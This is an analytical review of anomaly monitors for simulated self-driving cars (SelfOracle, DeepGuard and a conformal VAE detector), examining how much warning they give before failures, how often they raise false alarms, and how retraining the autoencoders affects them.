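Stocco and colleagues report in the abstract of their SelfOracle paper that the monitor can predict 77% of failures up to six seconds in advance. Grewal and colleagues later got less favourable results. On average, SelfOracle raised an alarm one second before 94% of failures, but three seconds before only 64%. When faulty driving networks failed in sunshine, the three-second figure was 41%.

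### Where does the six-second figure come from?

In the main test by Stocco and colleagues, the scored window ended 50 frames before the failure. They then rescored the same recordings with the window closer to the failure or further away, but didn't time each alarm. With 60 frames between the window and the failure, SelfOracle's scores still separated windows before failures from normal ones fairly well. Stocco and colleagues describe 60 frames as around six seconds, which is correct at 10 frames per second, but at 13 frames per second, the top of the simulator's range, it is 4.6 seconds.

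The 77% and the six seconds come from different measurements. The 77% is the recall in the main test at one threshold. For the other distances, the paper gives only the area under the precision-recall curve, which covers all thresholds. That area stayed fairly high at 60 frames, but it doesn't measure how many failures the monitor would have predicted that early at the threshold that gave 77%.

The main test is still good evidence that the monitors give useful warning in bad weather, because every alarm counted in the 77% came at least about four seconds before the failure.

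The monitor did almost as well far from a failure as close to it, which surprised Stocco and colleagues. They suggest this may be partly because they designed the simulated weather to worsen continuously and smoothly, and they advise readers to treat the result with care.

The simulator's settings show how strong this effect could be. Rain went from its lightest to its heaviest in about 30 seconds, so six seconds covered only a fifth of the range. If a car crashed when the rain peaked at 10,000 particles per second, the rate six seconds earlier was already about 8,000. Both scenes look very different from the sunny training images, so a monitor that could only recognise heavy rain would do nearly as well six seconds before a crash as one second before.

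The lead times in the Udacity simulator depend heavily on how quickly the researchers made the weather change. On a real road, fog can last for an hour, so a monitor might raise an alarm when the car enters the fog and the car might crash 40 minutes later. The alarm would be right about the conditions but wouldn't indicate when the crash would happen. If low sun blinds the camera just after a bend, the warning could be very short.

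### What counts as lead time?

Scoring alarms at a fixed time before the failure shows what share of failures came with that much warning, but not when the alarm started. An alarm that had already been sounding for a minute would pass at every time tested.

Researchers who predict accidents from dashcam videos usually time the first alarm instead. *VAGNet* (2026) defines the time-to-accident as the interval between the first frame whose risk score exceeds the threshold and the start of the accident. A model that flags frames indiscriminately can get a high average time, which *Domain-Enhanced Dual-Branch Model for Efficient and Interpretable Accident Anticipation* (2025) warns can be misleading. *Accident Anticipation via Temporal Occurrence Prediction* (2025) points out that a false alarm can pass for an early warning when an unrelated accident happens later. It therefore calculates the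 average only while the false alarm rate is below a set limit, and it counts a missed accident as zero seconds of warning.

A monitor that flags frames at random can appear to predict nearly every crash about two seconds ahead. Suppose it flags 5% of frames and the camera records 20 frames per second. It would flag at least one frame in the three seconds before about 95% of crashes, and in those cases its first alarm would come just over two seconds before the crash on average.

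*EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) timed SelfOracle's alarms before collisions with other vehicles, using Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, in the CARLA simulator. An alarm counted as a detection if it lasted at least three consecutive frames within the final three seconds before the collision. At a threshold meant to flag 5% of frames in safe drives, SelfOracle gave an average of 1.10 seconds of warning when other cars cut in on a highway and 1.67 seconds at an intersection. These averages exclude collisions that SelfOracle missed.

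Many of the alarms were also very brief. At least one flagged frame preceded 97.3% of the highway collisions, but random flagging would produce about the same result. Only 12.0% of the collisions had ten flagged frames in a row, or about half a second of alarm.

These results probably differ from the Udacity results largely because the failures had different causes. Cheng and colleagues provoked collisions by varying the positions, speeds and timing of the other vehicles, not by worsening the weather. A car that cuts in changes only part of the image, shortly before the collision, so an autoencoder may have nothing unusual to detect six seconds earlier.

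*BATON* (2026), a benchmark of handovers between drivers and automation on real roads, reports lead time more informatively. It fixes the number of false alarms per hour, then gives the share of events that had an alarm at least one, two or three seconds ahead. In one of its tasks, at one false alarm per hour, a model caught 28% of the handovers, 24% with at least two seconds of warning and 12% with at least three. Neither Stocco and colleagues nor Grewal and colleagues report SelfOracle's results this way, so it is hard to tell how much warning it gives at a false alarm rate that drivers would accept.

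### How quickly does recall fall with distance?

Grewal and colleagues tested SelfOracle on existing Udacity recordings that contained 265 failures by versions of DAVE-2. They divided the recordings into three benchmarks:

- **Extreme weather:** 21 one-lap drives with a day-night cycle, rain, fog or snow, or with the day-night cycle combined with one of the others.
- **Moderate weather:** 30 one-lap drives in milder rain, fog or snow, without strong changes in light.
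- **Faulty networks:** drives in sunshine by networks that researchers had deliberately damaged, for example by training them inadequately.

Earlier studies had used windows with a fixed number of frames. Grewal and colleagues used one-second windows instead, because the recordings came from different computers and had different frame rates. They calculated the actual frame rate of each drive, took the highest score in each window, and compared it with a threshold from a gamma curve fitted to scores from sunny drives.

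The table gives SelfOracle's recall at each distance, with precision in brackets.

| Benchmark | 1 second ahead | 2 seconds ahead | 3 seconds ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme weather | 100% (73%) | 96% (73%) | 89% (70%) |
| Moderate weather | 98% (51%) | 91% (47%) | 62% (33%) |
| Faulty networks | 82% (77%) | 49% (61%) | 41% (56%) |
| Mean | 94% (67%) | 79% (60%) | 64% (53%) |

Each distance seems to refer to a separate one-second window, because recall sometimes falls as the distance grows, which couldn't happen if the longer periods included the shorter ones. An alarm "3 seconds ahead" may therefore have come anywhere between two and three seconds before the failure.

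Between one and three seconds of warning, recall fell by 11 percentage points in extreme weather and by 36 in moderate weather. The smaller drop fits the caution that Stocco and colleagues gave about their own result, since heavy snow or darkness looks almost the same two seconds earlier. Mild rain probably raises the reconstruction loss to near the threshold, so whether an alarm sounds in a particular second depends on what else is in view.

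The results for faulty networks are harder to explain. These cars drove in sunshine on familiar tracks, so the weather could not have raised the loss, yet SelfOracle raised an alarm one second ahead of 82% of the failures. The most likely reason is that when a car drifts towards the edge of the road, its camera films the road from an angle that is rare in the training images. At 30 miles per hour, a car covers 13 metres in its last second on the road, so the alarm may have been a response to a failure that had already begun. That would also explain why recall was only 49% at two seconds. Some cars may have weaved for several seconds before they left the road, which could account for part of the 41% recall at three seconds.

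The mean weights each benchmark equally and would change with a different mix of failures. The first two rows are more relevant to an engineer who expects mostly bad weather, and the third to one testing an unfinished driving network.

Precision also fell with distance, mainly because there were fewer correct alarms, while the number of false alarms changed much less. The precision figures are less certain than the recall figures because the paper is inconsistent about which drives the false alarms came from. Grewal and colleagues write in the method section that they counted false alarms in sunny drives, but in the results section they write that they measured precision in the anomalous conditions.

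Some features of the test favour SelfOracle. Grewal and colleagues tried five accepted false-alarm rates, from 0.05 down to 0.00001, and reported each method at the rate that gave the best results on the test recordings. For SelfOracle this was 0.01. They judged the results by the F₃ score, which combines precision and recall but weights recall much more heavily because a missed failure is worse than a false alarm. SelfOracle's mean F₃ score was 89% at one second, 75% at two and 61% at three. Choosing the best of only five rates probably gives a small advantage, but an engineer with no recorded crashes would not know which rate to pick.

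The test also put the autoencoder at a disadvantage by using the original VAE with a code of two numbers, although Stocco and Tonella had already found that a code of 16 numbers caught more failures in rain. A better autoencoder might have had higher recall at three seconds, at least in moderate weather.

The scoring rules also make a large difference. At the same accepted rate of 0.01, the VAE caught only 56% of failures in the 2020 test, though all of them occurred in unfamiliar weather or light. In the 2024 test, it caught 95% in extreme weather, averaged over the three distances. The later test looked for alarms much closer to the failure and used the highest score in each window, whereas the earlier one averaged the scores of recent frames. The later test also included only one type of driving network. The drop in recall between one and three seconds is therefore more informative than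 comparing either figure with the 77% from 2020.

### Is three seconds enough?

It depends on the car's speed, how hard it can brake and how long the driver or backup system takes to respond. A car that travels at speed v and brakes at a constant rate a stops after v/a seconds and v²/2a metres. Without braking, it would cover the same distance in v/2a seconds. To stop before a fixed point on the road, it therefore needs a warning of at least

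warning time = response time + v/2a

Braking at 7 metres per second squared (m/s²) is a hard stop on a dry road. Braking at 3 m/s² is a gentler stop, or a hard one on a slippery road. A car covers 40 metres in three seconds at 30 miles per hour and 94 metres at 70.

| Speed and braking rate | Time to stop | Distance to stop | Shortest warning, with instant response | Time left to respond after a 3-second warning |
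|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mph, 7 m/s² | 1.9 s | 13 m | 1.0 s | 2.0 s |
| 30 mph, 3 m/s² | 4.5 s | 30 m | 2.2 s | 0.8 s |
| 70 mph, 7 m/s² | 4.5 s | 70 m | 2.2 s | 0.8 s |
| 70 mph, 3 m/s² | 10.4 s | 163 m | 5.2 s | None (2.2 s too late) |

Grewal and colleagues consider three seconds sufficient at 30 miles per hour, the cruising speed in their recordings, and cite earlier work in the same simulator. The table supports this for an automatic brake on a dry road. Such a brake would need one second of warning plus its own short delay, so the mean recall at two seconds (79%) better indicates how many failures it could prevent than the mean recall at one second (94%).

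A human driver would have a much smaller margin, with two seconds to notice the alarm, look at the road, understand the problem and press the brake. Someone already watching the road might manage this, but someone reading probably would not. A driver who needs the full two seconds could avoid at most the 64% of failures that had an alarm three seconds ahead. The share would be lower if some of those alarms came only two seconds ahead.

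*DeepGuard* (Hussain, Ali and Hong, 2021) cites a more optimistic estimate, that drivers could avoid 90% of accidents with a warning of up to 1.5 seconds. That estimate appears in a discussion of rear-end collisions, where the driver is already in control of the car. A person who has handed over the driving would also have to take back control in that time.

The conditions that set off these monitors also tend to make braking worse. Rain and snow reduce a tyre's grip, so the rows for 3 m/s² often apply. At that braking rate and 30 miles per hour, a three-second warning leaves 0.8 seconds to respond, which is very little for a person but could be enough for an automatic system.

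Many failures can be avoided without stopping completely. A car drifting out of its lane may need only a small steering correction, and one entering a bend too fast may need only to slow down. When another car cuts in, the driver has to match its speed, which usually takes less braking than a full stop. A warning of one or two seconds could be enough in these cases if whoever takes over knows at once what to do. An autoencoder's alarm doesn't help much with that, because it shows only that the scene is unusual.

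A warning too short to prevent a crash can still have some use. Cheng and colleagues chose their three-second limit from research on seat belts that tighten before an impact, where warning times range from 0.5 to 3 seconds. They say three seconds may not be enough time to intervene, because the time required varies with speed, braking ability and road conditions.

The Udacity recordings can't show how much warning a monitor would give at 70 miles per hour. If bad weather surrounds the car, the warning time may not depend much on speed. If the unfamiliar scenery begins at a particular place, such as a flooded stretch of road, the monitor can react only once that place comes into view. A warning from 40 metres away gives a car three seconds at 30 miles per hour but only 1.3 seconds at 70, when it also needs more time to stop.

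### What happens when the car acts on the alarm?

Hussain and colleagues connected the alarm to the car's controls. Their system, DeepGuard, uses an autoencoder and a threshold much like SelfOracle, but responds more strongly as the reconstruction loss rises.

| Reconstruction loss | Response |
|---|---|
| 0.050 to 0.055 | The driving network continues, in case the disturbance soon passes |
| 0.055 to 0.059 | A lane-departure warning alerts the driver, who can take over |
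| 0.059 to 0.069 | The car also slows down |
| 0.069 or more | An emergency brake stops the car, and the driver takes control |

They chose the highest level because most of the collisions in their experiments happened when the loss was above 0.069. Relying on a fixed limit is a weakness in the design, since the size of the loss depends on the autoencoder and the track. A different autoencoder might produce a loss of 0.069 on a sunny day, or never reach it in fog. The paper gives the same limits for all three types of autoencoder tested.

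The team used Stocco and colleagues' extended version of the Udacity simulator, with the same three tracks, types of weather and driving networks. They retrained the networks on 120,624 new images. The table gives the results for the VAE, which caught the most failures. The last column is the share of failures that the VAE predicted, multiplied by the share of those predicted failures that the responses prevented.

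| Driving network | Failures predicted | Predicted failures prevented | All failures prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chauffeur | 120 of 128 (94%) | 91% | 85% |
| DAVE-2 | 184 of 220 (84%) | 88% | 74% |
| Epoch | 207 of 259 (80%) | 89% | 71% |

With the other two autoencoders, the responses prevented 86% to 89% of the predicted failures. The similar figures suggest that the outcome after an alarm depended little on which autoencoder had raised it.

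DeepGuard's higher recall doesn't show that it predicts failures better than SelfOracle. Stocco and colleagues didn't count late alarms as successes when they tested SelfOracle, while Hussain and colleagues set no minimum reaction time for DeepGuard. An alarm one second before a crash could therefore count as a success for DeepGuard and a miss for SelfOracle. Hussain and colleagues found that predictions improved closer to the dangerous conditions, when less time remained to act, and they acknowledge this trade-off.

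The prevention figures are encouraging but weak evidence that a warning often leaves enough time for an automatic response at 30 miles per hour. Hussain and colleagues give only percentages, and they don't say how they established that a car would have crashed without the response. If a car brakes at a bend in fog and doesn't crash, the braking may have prevented a crash, or the driving network may have been about to handle the bend safely. They describe no matching drives with the responses switched off, which would have helped to distinguish these cases. They also don't say how long before each expected failure the response began, or which response prevented it.

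Preventing failures on an empty track is also fairly easy if the car is allowed to stop. A car that stops whenever the scenery looks unusual will rarely leave the road, and in this simulator there are no cars behind it. In the drives with added weather and darkness, the VAE raised 963 false alarms and 511 correct ones, and each false alarm could have slowed or stopped a car that was in no danger.

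## How often do the monitors raise an alarm without a failure?

Most of SelfOracle's alarms in bad weather were false. With the accepted false-alarm rate ε set to 0.05, its VAE raised 405 correct alarms and 1,027 false ones in the 2020 test drives with added weather or darkness. In sunshine it raised up to 55 false alarms per hour.

When a monitor raises a false alarm in sunshine, the autoencoder has reconstructed a familiar scene badly. False alarms in rain or fog are harder to judge because the scene really was unfamiliar.

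### How many alarms were false?

The table gives the VAE's results from Stocco and colleagues.

| | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms, out of 526 failures | 405 | 294 |
| False alarms in added weather or darkness | 1,027 | 619 |
| Precision in added weather or darkness | 28% | 32% |
| False positive rate in added weather or darkness | 11.9% | 5.2% |
| False positive rate in nominal conditions | 4.6% | 0.2% |

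The stricter threshold removed nearly all the false alarms in sunshine but only 40% of those in bad weather. It also lost 27% of the correct alarms, so precision hardly improved. The single-layer autoencoder had almost the same precision, 30% at the looser setting and 34% at the stricter one. A higher threshold separates sunshine from rain well, but not rain that the car can handle from rain that makes it crash. Grewal and colleagues later measured an average precision of 60% under different scoring rules.

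In the introduction to their preprint, Stocco and colleagues report the 77% recall alongside a false alarm rate of 1% in nominal conditions, but their results table shows that the VAE had a false alarm rate of 4.6% at the threshold that gave this recall. At the stricter threshold, the rate was 0.2%, but recall was only 56%. The published paper's introduction leaves out the 1% figure.

The false positive rates in the table also understate how much of the time the alarm was on. Stocco and colleagues left out repeated false alarms because they assumed the first would already have started a safety response. They don't report how many windows they dropped, but their counts allow an estimate. The convolutional autoencoder raised no alarms at ε = 0.01, so its 16,242 failure-free windows should be the full set. The table has only 8,649 for the VAE at ε = 0.05, which suggests that about 7,600 were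 dropped.

If the missing 7,593 windows were all repeated alarms, the VAE flagged 53% of the failure-free windows in added weather or darkness, and an average false alarm lasted about 25 seconds. That duration is plausible because the weather took 60 seconds to grow heavier and then lighter again. A random alarm that was on 53% of the time would have caught about 53% of the failures, so the VAE's 77% is less impressive than the 12% false positive rate makes it seem. The paper's area under the ROC curve, 0.924, must also leave out repeated alarms, because with 77% recall at a 53% false positive rate, the area could be at most 0.88.

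The paper reports similar false positive rates for the VAE and DeepRoad at ε = 0.05, but by the same estimate, the DeepRoad version flagged only about 28% of the failure-free windows. A fairer comparison is with the VAE at ε = 0.01, where the VAE flagged about 31%. The VAE still did better, catching 56% of the failures to DeepRoad's 33%.

Some of the 1,027 false alarms may have been early warnings that continued until they counted as correct. At most one false alarm could have led into each of the 405 correct alarms this way, so at least 622 did not. Even if the scoring excluded every early warning, precision would be at most 39%.

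### Is an alarm in harmless rain an error?

A monitor that raises an alarm in harmless rain has correctly detected unfamiliar conditions but wrongly predicted a failure. Stocco and colleagues argue that the false positive rate in mild rain or fog is an overestimate, because these conditions differ from the training conditions but often aren't severe enough to cause a failure.

Some alarms scored as false may have been justified. The driving network had never trained in rain, and nobody had shown that it could drive safely in it. In the paper's example drive, the car stopped following the centre of the road in light rain but didn't leave the road. A monitor that reacted to that drive would have detected a real decline in the driving, although the scoring would call its alarm false. A car that gets through a foggy bend on its only attempt might also still crash there one time in ten.

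Someone responding to an alarm needs to know whether the car is likely to crash, and novelty may not predict that well. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) measured how unusual a planning network's internal camera features were in each frame, then checked whether planning failures were more common in unusual frames. A planned path counted as a failure if it averaged more than two metres from the human driver's path over three seconds, or if it hit another road user when the human's path did not. The novelty scores had an AUC of 0.50 for features from the front camera and 0.53 for features arranged as a view from above, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

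The audit is only indirect evidence about reconstruction loss, because it used a different novelty score. It also evaluated planned paths on recordings, so small errors could not build up into a crash. Its validation images probably differed less from the training images than heavy snow differs from sunshine. Still, the audit shows that novelty can be useless for predicting failures when there is no severe weather to cause them.

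Whether an alarm in harmless rain is an error depends on what the alarm is for. It is correct and useful if engineers use alarms to choose which images to collect for the next version of the driving network, but it is a mistake if it brakes the car or hands control to a person. SelfOracle is meant to predict failures in time to prevent them, so it is fair to count these alarms as false.

### How many false alarms would a driver hear?

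The nominal false positive rate is a share of windows, so even a low rate can mean frequent false alarms in a car. A window lasts three seconds at 10 frames per second, so an hour has 1,200 windows. At ε = 0.05, a rate of 4.6% gives about 55 false alarms per hour, or nearly one a minute, even in sunny conditions, which are closest to the monitor's training data. At ε = 0.01, there are about 2.4 false alarms per hour.

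Both figures are approximate. Because of the dropped repeats, there could be fewer separate alarms per hour, but each could last longer than one window. The stricter figure also rests on little evidence. The nominal drives produced 122,432 images, or about three hours of driving, so 2.4 alarms per hour would be about eight alarms in total.

The 16,242 failure-free windows with added weather effects or darkness covered about 13.5 hours, so the VAE raised about 76 separate false alarms per hour at ε = 0.05 and 46 at ε = 0.01. Some drivers would tolerate the false alarm rate at ε = 0.01 in sunshine, but not in the weather the monitor is meant for.

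Other researchers have started to measure false alarms by driving time. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) argues for this because one harmless situation can set off several alarms in a row. With one false alarm allowed every two minutes, its monitor detected only 34% to 54% of the collision episodes in recorded driving. With one allowed every 30 seconds, it detected 71% to 84%. The study also notes that its validation set, at 50 minutes of driving, is too short to measure a rate of one false alarm per hour. *BATON* measured recall at that rate on real roads and describes its results as far below what a deployed system would need.

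Stocco and colleagues wrote in 2020 that false alarms may make drivers uncomfortable but are not dangerous. A year later, Stocco and Tonella wrote that false alarms could also be unsafe. The later view is more convincing for a system that acts on its own alarms, because a car that brakes hard on a clear road can be hit from behind. *LSRE* (2025), which presents another type of driving monitor, lists further problems: unnecessary slowdowns, unstable planning and drivers who switch the system off. In its tests, filtering the alarm over time cut false alarms in normal driving from 8.3% of frames to 1.0%. Filtering would help SelfOracle less because it already averages its losses over time.

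### What happens when failures are rare?

SelfOracle's 28% precision comes from drives where the cars failed about 40 times per hour, so it would be much lower in ordinary driving.

The table below is a hypothetical example based on a monitor that raises 2.4 false alarms per hour and catches 56% of failures, as the VAE did at ε = 0.01.

| Time between failures | False alarms per failure | Share of alarms that are correct |
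|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2.4 | 1 in 5 |
| 100 hours | 240 | 1 in 430 |
| 10,000 hours | 24,000 | 1 in 43,000 |

A car that fails once in 10,000 hours would drive far better than any network in these experiments, though most people would still worry about riding in it. Its human driver would hear tens of thousands of false alarms for every correct one and would probably ignore every alarm. For one alarm in ten to be correct, the monitor could raise only about five false alarms in 10,000 hours, nearly 5,000 times fewer than in the illustration.

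The calculation is optimistic in one respect, because it combines the false-alarm rate in sunshine with recall in bad weather. Any driving in harmless rain would add false alarms. The calculation could be too pessimistic if failures happened mostly in rare, severe weather and the monitor raised no alarms the rest of the time. An engineer could accept lower recall in exchange for fewer alarms, but this option is limited because recall was close to zero at values of ε below 0.01.

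In the 2020 results, the VAE's precision was lowest where failures were rarest. It was only 20% with Chauffeur, against 33% with DAVE-2 and 32% with Epoch, even though the VAE had a lower false positive rate with Chauffeur (10%, against 13% and 15%) and higher recall. Chauffeur drove best of the three, so there were fewer failures to predict and more failure-free windows in which the VAE could raise a false alarm.

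Comparing precision between studies can therefore be misleading. *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compares its own method, which uses the image generator Stable Diffusion, with SelfOracle's published counts for DAVE-2 at ε = 0.01. The method's best version in this comparison had a precision of 66%, compared with 37% for SelfOracle's VAE, and the study concludes that this version is less prone to false alarms. But its false positive rate was 15%, higher than the VAE's 6%.

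The new method had higher precision because its test had only 480 failure-free windows, while SelfOracle's had 3,142. Both tests had 196 failures. With a 15% false positive rate on 3,142 windows, the new method would have raised about 471 false alarms and had a precision of 23%. It caught more failures (72% against 55%), so it may still be the better choice for some uses, but the comparison doesn't show that it raises fewer false alarms.

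### Why are there false alarms in sunshine?

Stocco and Tonella trace many of the false alarms in nominal driving to class imbalance, meaning that some kinds of scene are much rarer than others in the training images. An autoencoder learns by reducing its average loss over these images. If most of a track is open road and one short stretch has an unusual background, the network can reach a low average loss while reconstructing that stretch badly. The loss then rises whenever the car drives through that stretch, even in perfect weather.

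The driving network was trained on the same track as the autoencoder, but it may have no trouble with a scene that has an unusual background, because it only has to predict a steering angle and the background might not affect that. Stocco and Tonella found that DAVE-2 handled scenes that were rare in training better than the autoencoder did.

One solution is to collect the frames that caused false alarms and train the autoencoder further on them, which requires no labels. Choosing only harmless frames is difficult, and training on a dangerous scene would stop the monitor from raising an alarm for it.

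### Using the driving network's confidence to choose frames

Stocco and Tonella tried two ways to judge whether a frame was harmless. One uses MC-Dropout to measure the uncertainty in the driving network's steering. They computed the steering angle 128 times for each image, each time with a new random selection of the network's nodes switched off. The closer together the 128 angles are, the lower the uncertainty.

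The other measure is the car's distance from the centre of the road. The limit is 1.5 metres on the Lake and Mountain tracks and 0.5 metres on the Jungle track, where the road is narrower. The simulator provides the car's exact position, but a real car would have to estimate it.

A frame qualifies for retraining if its reconstruction loss is above the alarm threshold and either the driving network is confident or the car is close enough to the centre, depending on which measure is used. Stocco and Tonella call such a frame a likely false positive. In sunny test drives, network confidence selected 92% of the frames that had caused alarms, and distance from the centre selected 91%.

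Those percentages show that the measures accept harmless frames, but not that they reject dangerous ones, because a rule that accepted every frame would have scored 100%. The driving network could already complete several sunny laps without a failure, so nearly all the alarms in these drives were false.

### How does the retraining work?

In their earlier method, Stocco and Tonella removed many of the training frames that the autoencoder already reconstructed well and added copies of the likely false positives. In one example, they kept 1,157 of 2,314 well-reconstructed frames and included 26 likely false positives twice each, for a total of 1,209 training frames.

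The newer method keeps each image once and gives it a weight based on its reconstruction loss:

weighted loss = Σ wᵢ × L(xᵢ, xᵢ′)

Here L is the reconstruction loss for image xᵢ, and wᵢ is that image's weight. If one frame has a loss of 100 and another has 400, the second contributes four times as much to the total in ordinary training. If each weight equals the frame's initial loss, the second contributes 16 times as much, so training puts much more emphasis on reducing its loss. Stocco and Tonella use the weights only during retraining.

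Either method can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a network gets worse at what it had already learned. In Stocco and Tonella's example from the Lake track, changing the mix of images fixed many false alarms but created new ones in a stretch of about 200 frames that had none before. Weighting caused less forgetting than changing the mix did.

### Did retraining reduce false alarms?

The 2021 study tested eight versions of the autoencoder on the three Udacity tracks. The table shows five of them before and after weighted retraining, with frames chosen by network confidence. False alarms are counted in frames from sunny drives and averaged over the tracks. Recall and precision are for predicting failures in rain three seconds ahead.

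| Code size and training loss | False-alarm frames | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, pixel difference | 156 → 63 | 66% → 67% | 60% → 73% |
| 4, pixel difference | 152 → 27 | 81% → 91% | 69% → 86% |
| 8, pixel difference | 162 → 14 | 83% → 95% | 68% → 82% |
| 16, pixel difference | 154 → 16 | 88% → 95% | 70% → 82% |
| 16, full VAE loss | 149 → 11 | 73% → 91% | 70% → 90% |

With a code of at least four numbers, these versions produced over 80% fewer false-alarm frames and caught more failures. When Stocco and Tonella chose frames by distance from the centre instead, the average for the last version in the table fell to three false-alarm frames. The older method usually helped less, and with a code of two numbers on the Mountain track, it raised the number of false-alarm frames from 91 to 114.

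The precision figures are not comparable with SelfOracle's 28%. Stocco and Tonella counted correct alarms only in rainy drives and false alarms only in sunny ones, so an alarm in rain that caused no failure did not lower the precision.

The drop in false alarms also depends on the old threshold, which they kept when counting false alarms and failures even though their method calls for a new one after retraining. Retraining lowers the losses on sunny frames, so fewer of those frames reach the old threshold. If engineers recomputed the threshold for the same accepted rate of 5%, about 5% of sunny frames would again be above it. The new threshold would be lower, so the benefit would mostly be higher recall. Engineers who wanted fewer false alarms would have to keep the old threshold or choose a smaller ε.

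The study doesn't show how much the choice of frames or the weights contributed to the improvement. Stocco and Tonella first trained each autoencoder for up to 100 passes through the images, and retraining added up to 50 more. They don't report comparing this with 50 more passes of ordinary training, which might also have reduced the losses in rare scenes. They tested the retrained monitors on the same three tracks, so the results apply to a car that repeats a known route.

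The rise in recall is surprising. Because the threshold was unchanged, the monitor could catch more failures only if its losses in rain had gone up. Perhaps further training on sunny images specialised the autoencoder and made it worse at reconstructing rain. This would be a welcome side effect, but it also means retraining can change the losses in conditions absent from the new images.

### Can retraining teach the monitor to accept danger?

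Stocco and Tonella recognise that if the driving network happens to behave well in a scene the monitor should treat as abnormal, the scene may enter the training set and make the monitor less sensitive to similar ones. They report that this didn't happen in their experiments, because the retrained monitors still caught most failures.

The 2021 results are only weak evidence on this point, since all the retraining frames came from sunny drives. They show that a monitor can be retrained on more sunny frames and still detect heavy rain. The risk is greater when the new frames contain unfamiliar weather that the car has so far handled.

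In *Towards Anomaly Detectors that Learn Continuously*, Stocco and Tonella (2020) drove DAVE-2 on the Lake track in light rain, at most a tenth of the simulator's maximum, and retrained the VAE on the frames that appeared to be false alarms. They identified 134 of the 143 such frames using network confidence, but only 65 using distance from the centre. After retraining, the number of likely false alarms fell from 143 to 13, and the false positive rate from 13.5% to 1.1%.

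So the monitor can learn to accept harmless rain. But only two failures occurred in the experiment, far too few to show that the monitor remained reliable. It caught both, before and after retraining, but a monitor that catches half of all failures would catch two out of two a quarter of the time. The car also drove at 15 miles per hour, half the usual speed, which probably made the rain easier to handle.

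The monitor still needs to be retrained on light rain and then tested in heavy rain. Stocco and Tonella retrained and tested it in light rain in 2020, then retrained it on sunshine and tested it in heavy rain in 2021. Heavy rain looks like a stronger version of light rain, so an autoencoder that has learned to reconstruct light rain may also reconstruct heavy rain better, and the monitor would then raise its alarm later or not at all.

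Retraining may reduce recall, though the evidence in the 2021 data is slight. With a code of two numbers trained on the pixel difference, weighted retraining lowered recall on the Jungle track from 36% to 32% when frames were chosen by network confidence, and to 28% when they were chosen by distance from the centre. The older method lowered recall on the Mountain track from 61% to 42%. The Jungle figures after retraining are all multiples of 4%, which suggests there were only about 25 failures, so the drops there would be one or two failures. With larger codes, retraining mostly did not reduce recall.

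The method also assumes that the driving network's confidence is justified, but a network can be confident in its steering and still be wrong. A car can also be in the middle of the road two seconds before it misses a bend. Weighting by loss makes such a mistake worse because the frames with the highest reconstruction loss get the most weight. If a dangerous frame passes the check, the monitor learns to accept it faster than any other frame in the set.

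Engineers could reduce the risk by waiting before they use a frame and discarding it if a failure follows within several seconds. They could also keep recordings of past failures and reject any retrained monitor that misses a failure the old one caught. Stocco and Tonella list this kind of check among the open problems for monitors that continue to learn, but their experiments address only which frames to choose.

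## What do the studies in the CARLA simulator show?

In the main CARLA experiments, a VAE-based monitor detected heavier rain about a second after the rain exceeded the training conditions. Those experiments don't show how long before a crash the monitor would have raised an alarm.

*Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) tests a monitor on emergency braking in rain and on steering past misleading lines painted on the road. Like SelfOracle, the monitor uses the squared reconstruction error, but it compares each new error with errors on held-out images instead of fitting a gamma curve to set a threshold.

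### How does the detector turn errors into an alarm?

Cai and Koutsoukos keep a calibration set of nominal images that the VAE never trains on, and record the VAE's error on each. During a drive, the encoder turns each frame into a distribution over codes. The detector draws N codes from that distribution (5, 10 or 20 in the experiments) and decodes them, which gives N slightly different reconstructions, each with its own error.

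Each error then gets a p-value, which is the share of calibration errors that are at least as large. If two of 100 calibration errors are at least as large as the new one, the p-value is 0.02. P-values for ordinary images should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, while those for unfamiliar images should be close to 0. This method is called conformal anomaly detection. If the new image and the calibration images are independent draws from the same source, the p-value falls below 0.05 at most about 5% of the time, whatever the distribution of the errors.

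The detector combines the N p-values as if it were betting that they will be small. For a number b between 0 and 1, each p-value p multiplies the stake by b × p^(b − 1). With b = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 5, one of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and one of 0.81 cuts it to 0.56. If the p-values are independent and evenly spread, the bet is fair and the stake stays at 1 on average. Such a quantity is called a martingale. Nobody knows the best b in advance, so the detector averages over all of them:

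M = ∫₀¹ [b × p₁^(b − 1)] × … × [b × p_N^(b − 1)] db

M rises far above 1 only when several p-values are small.

The last step checks whether M stays high from frame to frame. The detector keeps a running total S, which starts at zero and can't fall below it:

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + log M(t − 1) − δ)

The constant δ pulls the total down during ordinary driving. The monitor raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold τ.

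The invented example below uses N = 3, δ = 1 and τ = 6. An ordinary frame has p-values of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.8, which give M = 0.39. An unfamiliar frame has p-values of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.01, which give M = 34. The car passes an odd road sign at frame 2 and enters rain at frame 4.

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | Ordinary | Sign | Ordinary | Rain | Rain | Rain | Rain |
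| log M | −0.9 | 3.5 | −0.9 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.6 | 3.1 | 5.6 | 8.1 |

The sign raises S to only 2.5, and the next ordinary frame lowers it again. The rain pushes S over the threshold at frame 7, three frames after the rain begins.

The detector's weak point is that all N reconstructions come from the same frame. If an image is hard to reconstruct, the errors will tend to be high together, so ten small p-values are much weaker evidence than ten independent ones. In the paper's example of a normal drive, the VAE reconstructed a speed limit sign badly, and M rose until the car had passed it. We therefore can't infer much from the 5% guarantee for a single p-value about how often the whole detector raises a false alarm, which depends on δ and τ. Cai and Koutsoukos chose these by searching for settings with an average delay below 25 frames, and they don't describe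 using a separate set of drives for the search.

### Emergency braking in worsening rain

In the braking test, a car travelling at 90 to 100 kilometres per hour approaches a stopped car about 100 metres ahead. One network uses the camera image to estimate the distance to the stopped car. A second network uses that estimate and the moving car's speed to control the brakes. The goal is to stop one to three metres short of the stopped car.

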